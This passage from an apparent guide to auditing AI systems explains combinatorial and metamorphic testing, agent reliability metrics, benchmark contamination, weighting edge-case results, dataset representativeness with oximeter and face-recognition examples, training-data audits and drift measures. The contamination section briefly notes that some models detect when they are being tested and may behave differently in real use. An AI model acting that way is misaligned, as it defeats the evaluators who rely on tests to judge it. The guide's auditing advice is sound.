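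Testing one case from each input class is less reliable for AI than for ordinary software. In an ordinary program, the same lines of code usually handle every temperature below 35°C, so one correct answer is good evidence about the others. A trained model has no such written rule and may be right at 34.2°C and wrong at 34.4°C. The laboratory therefore needs to test many cases from each class.

### Covering combinations of conditions

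Faults can also depend on several conditions at once. Suppose the laboratory lists ten yes/no conditions that might cause errors in the triage model. They can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, but six well-chosen tests cover all four yes/no combinations for every pair of conditions.

| Condition | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
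| Low temperature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Blood pressure missing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Misspelled notes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Came by ambulance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Takes a drug that slows the heart | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Needs an interpreter | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Has diabetes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
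| Came at night | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second visit this week | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 has every condition. Each condition also appears in two of the other five tests, and no two conditions share the same pair of tests. Any two conditions, such as diabetes and a low temperature, therefore occur in all four combinations across the six tests. Test 1 has both. Because the conditions appear in different pairs of tests, at least one test has diabetes without a low temperature and at least one has a low temperature without diabetes. Together they appear in at most four of tests 2 to 6, so at least one test has neither.

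There are ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so this design can include at most ten conditions. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) restates a 1973 theorem that gives the maximum number of conditions for any number of tests. Five tests can cover all pairs for at most four conditions, and seven tests for at most 15.

Coverage figures depend on what the tester counts. The six tests cover all 180 settings of two conditions (45 pairs with four settings each), 660 of the 960 settings of three conditions (69%), and six of the 1,024 settings of all ten conditions (about 0.6%). An audit report could truthfully state any of these percentages, so readers need to know which combinations it counts.

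One patient per test is also too few for a model that makes scattered errors. Even if the laboratory finds 30 patients who fit test 2 and the model is right about all of them, the failure rate in that group could be as high as about 10% by the rule of three. The laboratory would also need a different design if a test required an impossible combination. For example, replacing "has diabetes" with "is pregnant" would make test 1 require a pregnant patient over 80.

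### The evidence behind combinatorial testing

The case for testing small combinations of conditions comes from NIST studies of ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. In one, researchers reviewed 15 years of US medical device recalls. Only 109 of the 342 software-related recalls had enough detail to show how many conditions had triggered the failure. Testing every pair of conditions would have detected 97% of those 109 flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger.

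Other software had more complicated faults. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found a similar pattern. They also cited tests of planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where testing pairs of conditions exposed over 80% of the flaws in finding correct plans but only about half of those in the engine and interface.

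NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, but notes that no method guarantees finding every defect. Covering larger combinations takes many more tests, though still far fewer than exhaustive testing. For a device with 20 inputs and ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values, compared with 10²⁰ tests for every possible combination of inputs.

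The evidence has two weaknesses for an AI auditor. First, more than two thirds of the device recalls had to be left out, and the rest may underrepresent complicated failures if those were harder to describe. Second, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn reproduce the pattern with a model based on the branch conditions in code, the points where a program chooses between two paths. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from learned weights, so its failures need not follow the same pattern.

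Researchers have adapted the method anyway. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two techniques. One covers combinations of neuron activity in a network, which takes a lot of computation for large models, and the other covers combinations of labels for images showing several objects. *TestifAI* (2026) criticises earlier work for aiming at diversity and coverage without modelling how combined disturbances affect the system. For now, high combinatorial coverage of an AI system is useful for recording how much testing was done, but it is weak evidence that few faults remain.

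### Metamorphic testing

Testers need the correct answer for each case they construct, and a panel of doctors can label only so many. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids much of this work by checking whether outputs change as they should when inputs change. The tester may not know whether a patient is urgent, but the model should give the same answer if the nurse writes "pain in the chest" instead of "chest pain", and its risk score should not fall if the tester lowers the patient's blood oxygen and changes nothing else.

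Each of these rules is a metamorphic relation. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), such relations are economical because a tester defines each one once and can then apply it to millions of unlabeled inputs.

The largest study of the method on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The researchers collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2, all now several generations old. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and it changed its answer when the researchers paraphrased the input. They could tell without a label that at least one of the two answers was wrong.

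The team checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. In others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning or both answers were acceptable. If the checked violations were typical, the rate of real faults was about 11%, so an auditor shouldn't report the raw violation rate without a manual check.

The method also misses consistent errors. A triage model that never flags anyone and gives every patient the same risk score passes both example tests above. Cho and colleagues found that human labels exposed more faults overall, although the metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed. The method is probably most useful for comparing versions. Terragni suggests rerunning the same relations whenever the model or its prompt changes and watching for a rise in violations. Many of the false alarms will recur in each version, so they matter less in a comparison.

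### Simple tests that accurate models fail

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that combines metamorphic tests with simple labelled cases. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test uses short cases with obvious answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, and a directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. Templates with interchangeable words generate hundreds of cases from one idea.

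The models tested are now outdated, but the results still show that a high average score can hide frequent failures on particular kinds of sentences. BERT, a research model trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative, correctly classified 91.5% of ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 74% of template sentences in which neutral words separated the negation from a positive word. Commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 90% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

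Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the method by giving 18 participants, split into three groups of six, two hours to find faults in a model. Participants without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, which takes almost no effort to provide. The groups were small and the participants rated their own bugs, though a new rater reached nearly identical totals.

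### Searching for weak subgroups

Templates can also reveal a subgroup on which a model performs badly. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading model sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the roles were swapped, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The average error rate over both versions would be about 46%, which would hide the difference between men and women and suggest that the model is bad at negation in general.

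With real patients, the tester compares failure rates across many subgroups, so the earlier warning about multiple comparisons applies. Pairing values from the ten conditions in the table above gives 180 subgroups, and a significance test at the 5% level would flag about nine of them even if the model performed equally well in all of them. As a simple safeguard, the tester can search half of the data for weak subgroups and then test those subgroups on the other half. The anytime-valid tests in the previous section serve the same purpose when the auditor chooses cases during the audit.

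### Repeated runs and small disturbances

AI agents need further tests because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University defined twelve metrics in four groups to measure this and related problems.

| Group | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times |
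| Robustness | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Have a language model check records of the agent's work |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Its discrimination is good if it reports more confidence on the tasks it completes than on those it fails. The Brier score measures both by averaging the squared gap between confidence and result.

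To measure outcome consistency, the tester finds p, the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, then computes (2p − 1)² for each task and averages the results. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. Agent B completes every task in three runs out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Both are 60% accurate. A buyer could avoid agent A's failures by not giving it those four tasks, but couldn't do the same with agent B because it fails each task in some runs.

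The team reworded each instruction in five ways, changed date formats and field names, and introduced faults such as failed logins with a probability of 20%. The tests used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) used results from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The current version of the study covers 15 models, the newest from mid-2026.

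Both versions found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. In the current version, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over two years of new models. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

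An auditor can copy this design but should report accuracy alongside outcome consistency, because an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and running each task five times doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

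The team left safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. An audit can likewise set a separate limit for severe failures in its pass criteria.

A failure can also come from an error in the test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Testers should therefore check the key before attributing a surprising failure to the model.

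### Keeping test items out of the training data

Test items can leak into training data, a problem known as contamination, even when no one intends to cheat. Developers train large language models on much of the public internet, where many benchmarks are available. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise scores, and suggests keeping the questions or the answers private. An agent with web access can also look up published answers during the test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new variations of their tasks, partly to prevent this.

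In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the programme of blind tests mentioned earlier. Volunteer data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it, and volunteer model providers submit their models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes each model's name, task and score with a measure of uncertainty. Developers can therefore compare results on the same data without being able to train on it.

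AITE is still small. It began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. The first tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting results on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. Even if AITE showed that a model's score was genuine, a hospital would still need to test the model on patients like its own.

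Blind test data can also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who may submit many versions and see a score for each can keep the changes that raise the score, gradually fitting the model to data the developer has never seen. A testing body can limit this by restricting submissions or replacing the data periodically. Keeping the data secret does not prevent some models from detecting that they are being tested, and those models may behave differently in real use.

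### Why edge-case failure rates mislead

Suppose the laboratory tests the triage model on 100 patients in each of four situations and finds 72 errors in 400 cases, or 18%. This is not an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the laboratory deliberately included a far larger share of difficult cases than the hospital receives, like the auditor in the earlier example who drew half of the cases from patients over 80. If the laboratory had tested another 100 patients from the most difficult group, and the model had failed on them as often as on the first 100, the overall figure would have risen to about 22% without any change in the model.

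The usual reply is to weight each situation by how often it occurs.

| Situation | Share of arrivals | Errors in 100 tests | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete form, no low temperature | 90% | 2 | 1.8 points |
| Half-blank form only | 7% | 10 | 0.7 points |
| Low temperature only | 2.5% | 20 | 0.5 points |
| Both | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 points |

The contributions add up to 3.2%. For this to be a reasonable estimate of the failure rate in use, the situations must not overlap and must together include every patient. The laboratory must also draw real patients at random within each situation, since invented or hand-picked cases may be easier or harder than typical ones. Finally, the shares must be right. If 14% of arrivals had only a half-blank form, and ordinary arrivals fell to 83%, the estimate would rise to about 3.8%.

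Weighting does little to improve precision. The standard error of the 3.2% is about 1.3 points, and about 97% of the variance comes from the first row, because those patients are 90% of arrivals. Another thousand tests on patients with low temperatures would barely narrow the interval. A laboratory should spend most of its budget on ordinary patients to estimate the overall rate, but on unusual ones to find dangerous faults, so it will usually need two separate sets of cases to do both.

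A company that skips weighting and treats its edge-case failure rate as an upper limit assumes that people can tell which cases a model will find harder than ordinary ones. CheckList's template sentences looked trivial to a human reader, yet BERT failed them far more often than the ordinary sentences in its test set.

Some decisions don't require the overall rate. If the model is wrong about 40% of patients with both a low temperature and a half-blank form, the hospital can send those patients straight to a doctor, whether they are one arrival in 200 or one in 2,000.

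## Dataset studies: whether the data represent the people affected

An auditor needs to know who comes to the hospital to weight edge-case results by how often each situation occurs and to judge whether a test set is representative. Article 10 of the EU AI Act uses the word "representative" but does not say how to measure it, and researchers use the word in conflicting senses.

### Three meanings of "representative"

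In 1979, the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller found six meanings of "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) applied this list to AI datasets in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*. Three of the meanings matter most for an audit. Suppose that 8% of patients arriving at the hospital need an interpreter, and the laboratory can test the triage model on 1,000 patients.

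The test set could include each group in the same proportion as the population, so 80 of its patients would need an interpreter. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call this reflection. It is the natural choice for estimating overall accuracy.

It could instead include at least one patient for every relevant condition. In the previous section, one arrival in 200 had both a low temperature and a half-blank form. If those patients need an interpreter as often as anyone else, only one arrival in 2,500 has all three conditions. A proportional sample of 1,000 will probably include no such patients, so the laboratory has to seek them out.

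The third option is to include enough patients from each subgroup to measure the model's performance on it. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) describes coverage in this stricter sense, as a minimum count for each group regardless of the size of the others. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) cites a related proposal by Buolamwini and Raji for "user-representative" datasets, which have equal numbers from every subgroup of users.

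No set of 1,000 patients does well on all three. If the model is right about 76 of the 80 interpreter patients in a proportional sample, its measured accuracy for them is 95%, with a Wilson interval of about 88% to 98%. The estimate of sensitivity is less precise. If 6% of these patients are urgent, as in the hospital as a whole, only about five of the 80 are urgent. Even if the model flagged all five, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 57% to 100%. To measure accuracy in this group to within two points either way, the laboratory needs about 460 interpreter patients, which would require a proportional sample of about 5,700 patients.

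The usual measures also conflict. To measure reflection, an auditor can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of test patients but 45% of the hospital's patients are under 40, the statistic for age is at least 0.15. The auditor can instead use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the test patients' age distribution has the same shape as the hospital's but is shifted five years younger, the distance is five years.

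Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring coverage with diversity measures such as Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is each group's share of the dataset. With logarithms to base 2, a test set split 8% to 92% has an entropy of about 0.40, and one split evenly has an entropy of 1. The even split is more diverse by this measure but resembles the hospital much less.

AI researchers mostly aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading conference track in 2021. They found that 61% described their data in terms of coverage and 14% as a miniature of the population, though a paper could do both. An auditor who reads "representative" in a developer's documents should ask which meaning the developer intended.

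### Oversampling and reweighting

A laboratory can include extra patients from a small group to measure that group well, then weight the results by each group's true share to estimate overall accuracy, as in the edge-case example. Survey researchers do this routinely. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts based on a US survey that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults. The study's researchers weighted the answers to match the civilian population.

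Suppose the laboratory divides its 1,000 test patients evenly.

| | Patients tested | Correct | Accuracy | Share of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need an interpreter | 500 | 450 | 90% | 8% |
| Do not | 500 | 478 | 95.6% | 92% |

The raw accuracy of 92.8% does not describe any real group of patients. The weighted accuracy is 0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × 95.6%, or about 95.2%. The interval for interpreter patients now runs from about 87% to 92%, so the laboratory can report that the model falls short of 95% for them, which it could not have concluded from 80 patients.

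This makes the laboratory's overall figure less precise. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is about 0.85 points, compared with 0.68 for a simple random sample of 1,000, so the 1,000 patients give only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 640. Finding 500 interpreter patients also means searching the records of about 6,250 arrivals.

As with the edge cases, the result depends on the weights. If interpreter patients were 16% of arrivals instead of 8%, the weighted accuracy would be 94.7%, below the company's claim.

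### How an auditor checks a dataset

The auditor starts by defining the target population. A usable definition might be "adults who register at this hospital's emergency department, including those who leave before seeing a doctor", whereas "emergency patients" is too vague. The definition should also specify a time period, because the mix of patients changes.

Next, the auditor chooses a reference source that describes this population. The hospital's own registration records are probably better than a census, because people who need emergency care differ from residents in general. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. If the hospital doesn't record who needs an interpreter, the auditor has to collect that information or report that it is unknown whether the data represent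 these patients.

The auditor then compares the test set with the reference source, both on single traits and on combinations of traits. A test set could have the right share of women and the right share of people over 80 but include no women over 80. As traits are added, there are soon too many combinations for the data to cover. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large image collection. It could balance only one trait at a time because the combined categories were too small. They also observe that showing a mismatch is easier than proving a match, since the sample may differ in some way that nobody thought to check.

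Missing values also affect who is represented, because developers often drop incomplete records. If nurses leave the pain description blank more often for patients who use interpreters, a rule that deletes half-blank forms will remove many of these patients' records. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) reports that a commercial face-recognition system, at its default setting, found no face in 22% of the test images, most of which showed small faces from security cameras. A different setting reduced this to 3.3%. An evaluator who kept the default and ignored the failures would have removed most of the difficult images without noticing.

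Labels also need checking, since they can be less accurate for some groups than for others. The auditor can have a second panel of doctors label a sample from each subgroup, then compare the subgroups by how often the two panels agree.

Finally, the auditor reports performance for each subgroup, with the number of cases and an interval. For triage, the equal opportunity metric is much closer to what the hospital wants than demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, so that urgent patients in every group have the same chance of being flagged. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, which makes little sense if older patients are more often urgent.

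### Faults in training data and faults in test data

A model trained on few patients who use interpreters may do badly on them, and a laboratory that tests it on few such patients may fail to find out. Adding more of these patients to the training data might improve the model, while adding more to the test data only improves the measurement of its performance.

A good test set exposes a fault in the training data, but a fault in the test set can go unnoticed however good the training data are. In the most dangerous case, which is common, the developer splits a single dataset at random into training and test parts. Any group missing from the dataset is then missing from both parts, and the model's score looks fine. ISO/IEC TS 4213 would allow this, because it forbids overlap between the two parts but only recommends that the test data be representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a proposal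 to have each healthcare provider build an independent test set from its own patients, which would avoid the problem.

### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. An AI triage model that reads vital signs will use this estimate. The Star Tribune reported that, according to studies, oximeters miss three times as many cases of low oxygen in Black patients as in white patients.

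An audit of the triage model can miss such an error. If the oximeter reads too high for a patient with dark skin, the model receives a false value and may not flag the patient. If the panel of doctors sees the same reading, they may also call the patient non-urgent, and the test would then count the model's mistake as a correct answer. To find the error, someone has to compare the oximeter's reading with a blood sample.

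Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2013 called for manufacturers to test at least 10 people, of whom at least two had dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Nobody can measure a difference between groups reliably with two people in one of them. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft replacement, recommends much more:

- at least 150 healthy participants, with at least 25% in each of three skin-tone groups
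- at least 40% men and 40% women in each group
- at least 3,000 pairs of readings, each comparing the oximeter with a blood sample
- a difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups of less than 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is 70–85%, and less than 1.5 points above that

The FDA set the 25% minimum to include enough people to measure each group, not to match each group's share of the population. It also recommends assessing skin tone directly, by eye and with an instrument, and warns that the skin-tone scale is not a proxy for race. Direct assessment fits the suspected cause of the error, which is how pigment affects the light.

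Under the draft, the FDA presumes non-compliance, so the manufacturer has to show with statistical significance that the gaps are below the limits. The 3,000 readings can come from as few as 150 people, so they provide less information than 3,000 independent readings would.

The guidance isn't binding and was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the FDA had put the final version among its second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027.

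### Face recognition from 2019 to 2026

Face recognition has some of the largest subgroup studies of any AI technology. Their central measure is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as matches.

NIST's 2019 study is dated, but it set the pattern for later work. It covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people, according to *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms*. Geradts reports that false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and that in many algorithms they were highest for African, East Asian and South Asian faces. NIST (2019) found that, in searches of a large database, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

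NIST still tests new algorithms for these gaps. In *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold per algorithm to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and reports the best and worst groups.

Large gaps between groups remain, although overall accuracy has improved greatly since 2019. In *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation from June, Grother (2026) reported error rates for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and, at the same threshold, two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, or about 15 times as often.

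In November 2026 Geradts published tests of eight face recognition systems on images like those in criminal cases. Real security footage with known identities is scarce, so the main test used 4,991 computer-generated people, balanced over 18 ancestry groups. On passport photos, results hardly differed between groups. On simulated security images, the systems made false matches at two to three times the average rate for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian people, and hardly ever for Europeans. Newer systems were more accurate but not fairer, so auditors cannot rely on the link between accuracy and equity that NIST observed in 2019.

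The gap affects how courts weigh evidence. Forensic laboratories convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is if both images show the same person than if they show different people. When the same conversion rule was applied to everyone, the ratio was too high for Indonesian faces and too low for Northern European faces, a relative difference of more than fivefold.

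Geradts checked the results on two collections of real faces, each with equal numbers of people in four groups. The table shows each group's false match rate relative to the average, for six openly available systems.

| Group | BFW collection | RFW collection |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the lowest rate in both collections, but Black faces had a below-average rate in one and the worst rate in the other. Including equal numbers of people from each group therefore did not establish which group the systems treat worst. The collections also differ in image quality, which is higher in RFW.

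The effect of image quality is unsettled. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) also used computer-generated faces, and found that false positives tended to be highest for Black people, particularly women. In that experiment, the gaps in false positives shrank as the images got worse, while the gaps in missed matches grew. An auditor should test a system on images of the quality it will receive in use.

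Generated faces can fill gaps in a test set, but they introduce their own bias. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from one generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Faces that look too alike produce more false matches, however good the recognition system is. Using a second generator roughly halved the measured gap in likelihood ratios. Geradts concludes that synthetic faces show the direction of a bias but not its exact size.

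### When the developer keeps the training data secret

Many developers don't disclose what they trained a model on, which leaves the auditor with the developer's documentation and with statistical tests.

The most detailed documentation follows a template, such as the "datasheets for datasets" that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021. In a datasheet, the developer states whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set, how the sample was drawn, and how anyone checked that it was representative. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would also have the developer state the target population, the purpose of the sampling and the intended meaning of "representative".

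A completed form can still lack evidence for its claims. All 108 papers in their survey described how the researchers had collected the data, but ten simply asserted that it was representative. One datasheet for a set of Wikipedia passages declared it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Even honest developers may not know the answers. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that many rely on data from third parties, or on open data with incomplete documentation.

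*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a four-step method that uses statistical tests to check whether a developer trained a model on particular documents.

1. The auditor splits each document into passages and measures how well the model predicts the words in each one. Models tend to predict text better if they trained on it.
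2. A formula combines several such measures into one score per passage. The auditor fits it beforehand on documents whose status is known.
3. The auditor combines the passage scores into a document score, in a way that lets a few very well-predicted passages count heavily.
4. The auditor compares this score with those of calibration documents that are known not to be in the training data.

If k of n calibration documents score at least as high as the suspect document, its p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). For example, if two of 99 calibration documents score at least as high, the p-value is 0.03. For a document that the developer didn't use, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

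This guarantee requires the calibration documents to be exchangeable with unused suspect documents, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. A publisher who tests old articles against new ones could easily break this condition, because older writing may be more predictable to a model even if the model was not trained on it. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure of size δ raises the limit on false alarms from 5% to at most 5% + δ, but an auditor will seldom know δ. In one of their tests on medical records, a calibration set with too many long answers pushed the share of false accusations above the 10% target.

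With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected 15.6% of the scientific papers used in a model's initial training and about 53% of the medical records used to fine-tune another model. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the developer left a document out. If a developer used 100 of a publisher's 1,000 papers, the test would flag about 16 of those and 9 of the others, so more than a third of the positive results would be wrong. To produce a list of suspected documents, Niu and colleagues control the false discovery rate rather than the false alarm rate.

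Showing that a developer used some of a collection is easier than identifying which parts. When half of a collection of 100 papers was in the training data, the test of the whole collection detected this almost every time, but the list of papers flagged individually included fewer than 10% of those used.

The auditor also needs the probability the model assigns to each word, which ordinary chat access doesn't provide, and may need the developer's help to find documents known to be in or outside the training data. The method could help a laboratory check whether its test patients' notes had leaked into training, but it can't show what share of the training data came from interpreter patients. A well-built test set is still the auditor's best evidence on that concern, because it measures the harm that unbalanced training data might have caused.

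### Balanced data and unequal performance

Critics of data quotas are right that equal numbers in training data do not ensure equal performance. NIST lists under-representation in training as a possible cause of high false match rates, and *Representation Matters* (2021) concludes that representation in data is fundamental to models that work for everyone. But errors also have other causes, which extra data may not fix. NIST notes that a system can miss a true match because a photograph of a dark-skinned person is badly lit, or because the camera is at the wrong height for someone very tall or short. Similarly, training a triage model on more dark-skinned patients will not correct an oximeter that misreads dark skin.

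Geradts looked for such causes in the false match scores. Accounting for image quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations, so most of the gap had some other source. Because Geradts tested finished systems, the study can't show how much balanced training would have helped.

The objection applies much less to balanced test data, which are meant to reveal unequal performance. But it does mean an auditor shouldn't accept a balanced training set as proof of fairness. The FDA's draft handles this well by setting participant quotas and a separate limit on the gap in results.

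### Collecting sensitive traits

Reporting performance by skin tone or ethnicity requires recording those traits. Patients may not want to give this information to a software company, and a leak could harm them. European data protection law also restricts such records. Geradts notes that the law treats biometric data used to identify people as a special category that needs a specific legal basis.

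Guessing people's traits is a poor substitute for knowing them. Geradts tried to use a classifier to assign people in one photo collection to groups, but had to abandon the attempt because the classifier was right only 54% of the time. Even moderate errors in group labels make gaps in accuracy between groups look smaller. If 30% of the patients recorded as needing an interpreter didn't need one, the model's measured accuracy for the group would rise from 90% to about 91.7%.

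It would be better to leave the traits where they are. The hospital could run the model on its own computers and give the laboratory only the counts for each subgroup. Geradts did something similar with the commercial system, running it on a separate computer and keeping only group averages. The hospital should withhold counts for very small groups, since a row with one patient may identify that person. Withholding them limits the audit for the groups with the least evidence, so the report should name those groups as untested.

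## Observation after release: detecting drift

A test set that matches a system's users in March may not match them in December. Auditors look for such drift by observing the system in use. This gives them real cases, but they have little control over those cases and often have to wait for the correct answers. Banks have used the most common measure of drift since at least the 1990s, so a lending model is a convenient example.

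### Four kinds of drift in one lending model

Suppose a bank's model uses each applicant's income, age, debts and recent credit enquiries to predict the probability that the applicant will default, defined here as missing three payments within 12 months.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | The mix of applicants | An advertising campaign attracts many more people in their twenties, who default as often as earlier applicants with the same details |
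| Label drift | The share of applicants who default | A new broker sends the bank twice as many future defaulters, who look like earlier defaulters on paper |
| Concept drift | What the same details imply | A slump in tourism doubles the default risk of hotel workers whose incomes and debts have not changed |
| System change | The software, its settings or its data feed | An update starts recording missing incomes as zero |

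Input drift may do no damage if the model learned enough about young applicants in training. After label drift, the model may still rank applicants in roughly the right order, but its probabilities will be too low. Concept drift is the hardest to notice. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) point out in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* that the risk attached to a given credit score can change while the share of customers at each score stays the same.

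Real cases often combine several kinds of drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, which adds one enquiry to every record. The inputs have drifted, and three enquiries now indicate the same risk as two did before, but nobody has become a worse borrower. A measure of input drift can't distinguish this from a real change in who is applying, so someone has to investigate the cause.

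### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares the distribution of one variable now with its distribution when the developer built the model. The bank divides the variable into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where e is the expected share of applicants in a bin and a is the actual share now. Suppose the bank chose four income bins that each held 25% of the original applicants.

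| Income bin | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.070 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so gains and losses can't cancel out. The index is zero only if every share is unchanged.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the customary cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis. A value below 0.10 calls for no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. By this rule, the bank should investigate its value of 0.23. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2, which would make the same change "significant".

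### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Two samples from the same population will differ a little by chance, and the index is larger when the samples are small. According to *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), the index for two such samples follows a scaled chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of bins. Its average is therefore about

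(B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

for samples of size n and m. With ten bins and two samples of 200, this is 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. The index would exceed 0.10 about 35% of the time even though nothing had changed. With two samples of 20,000, the average would be only 0.0009.

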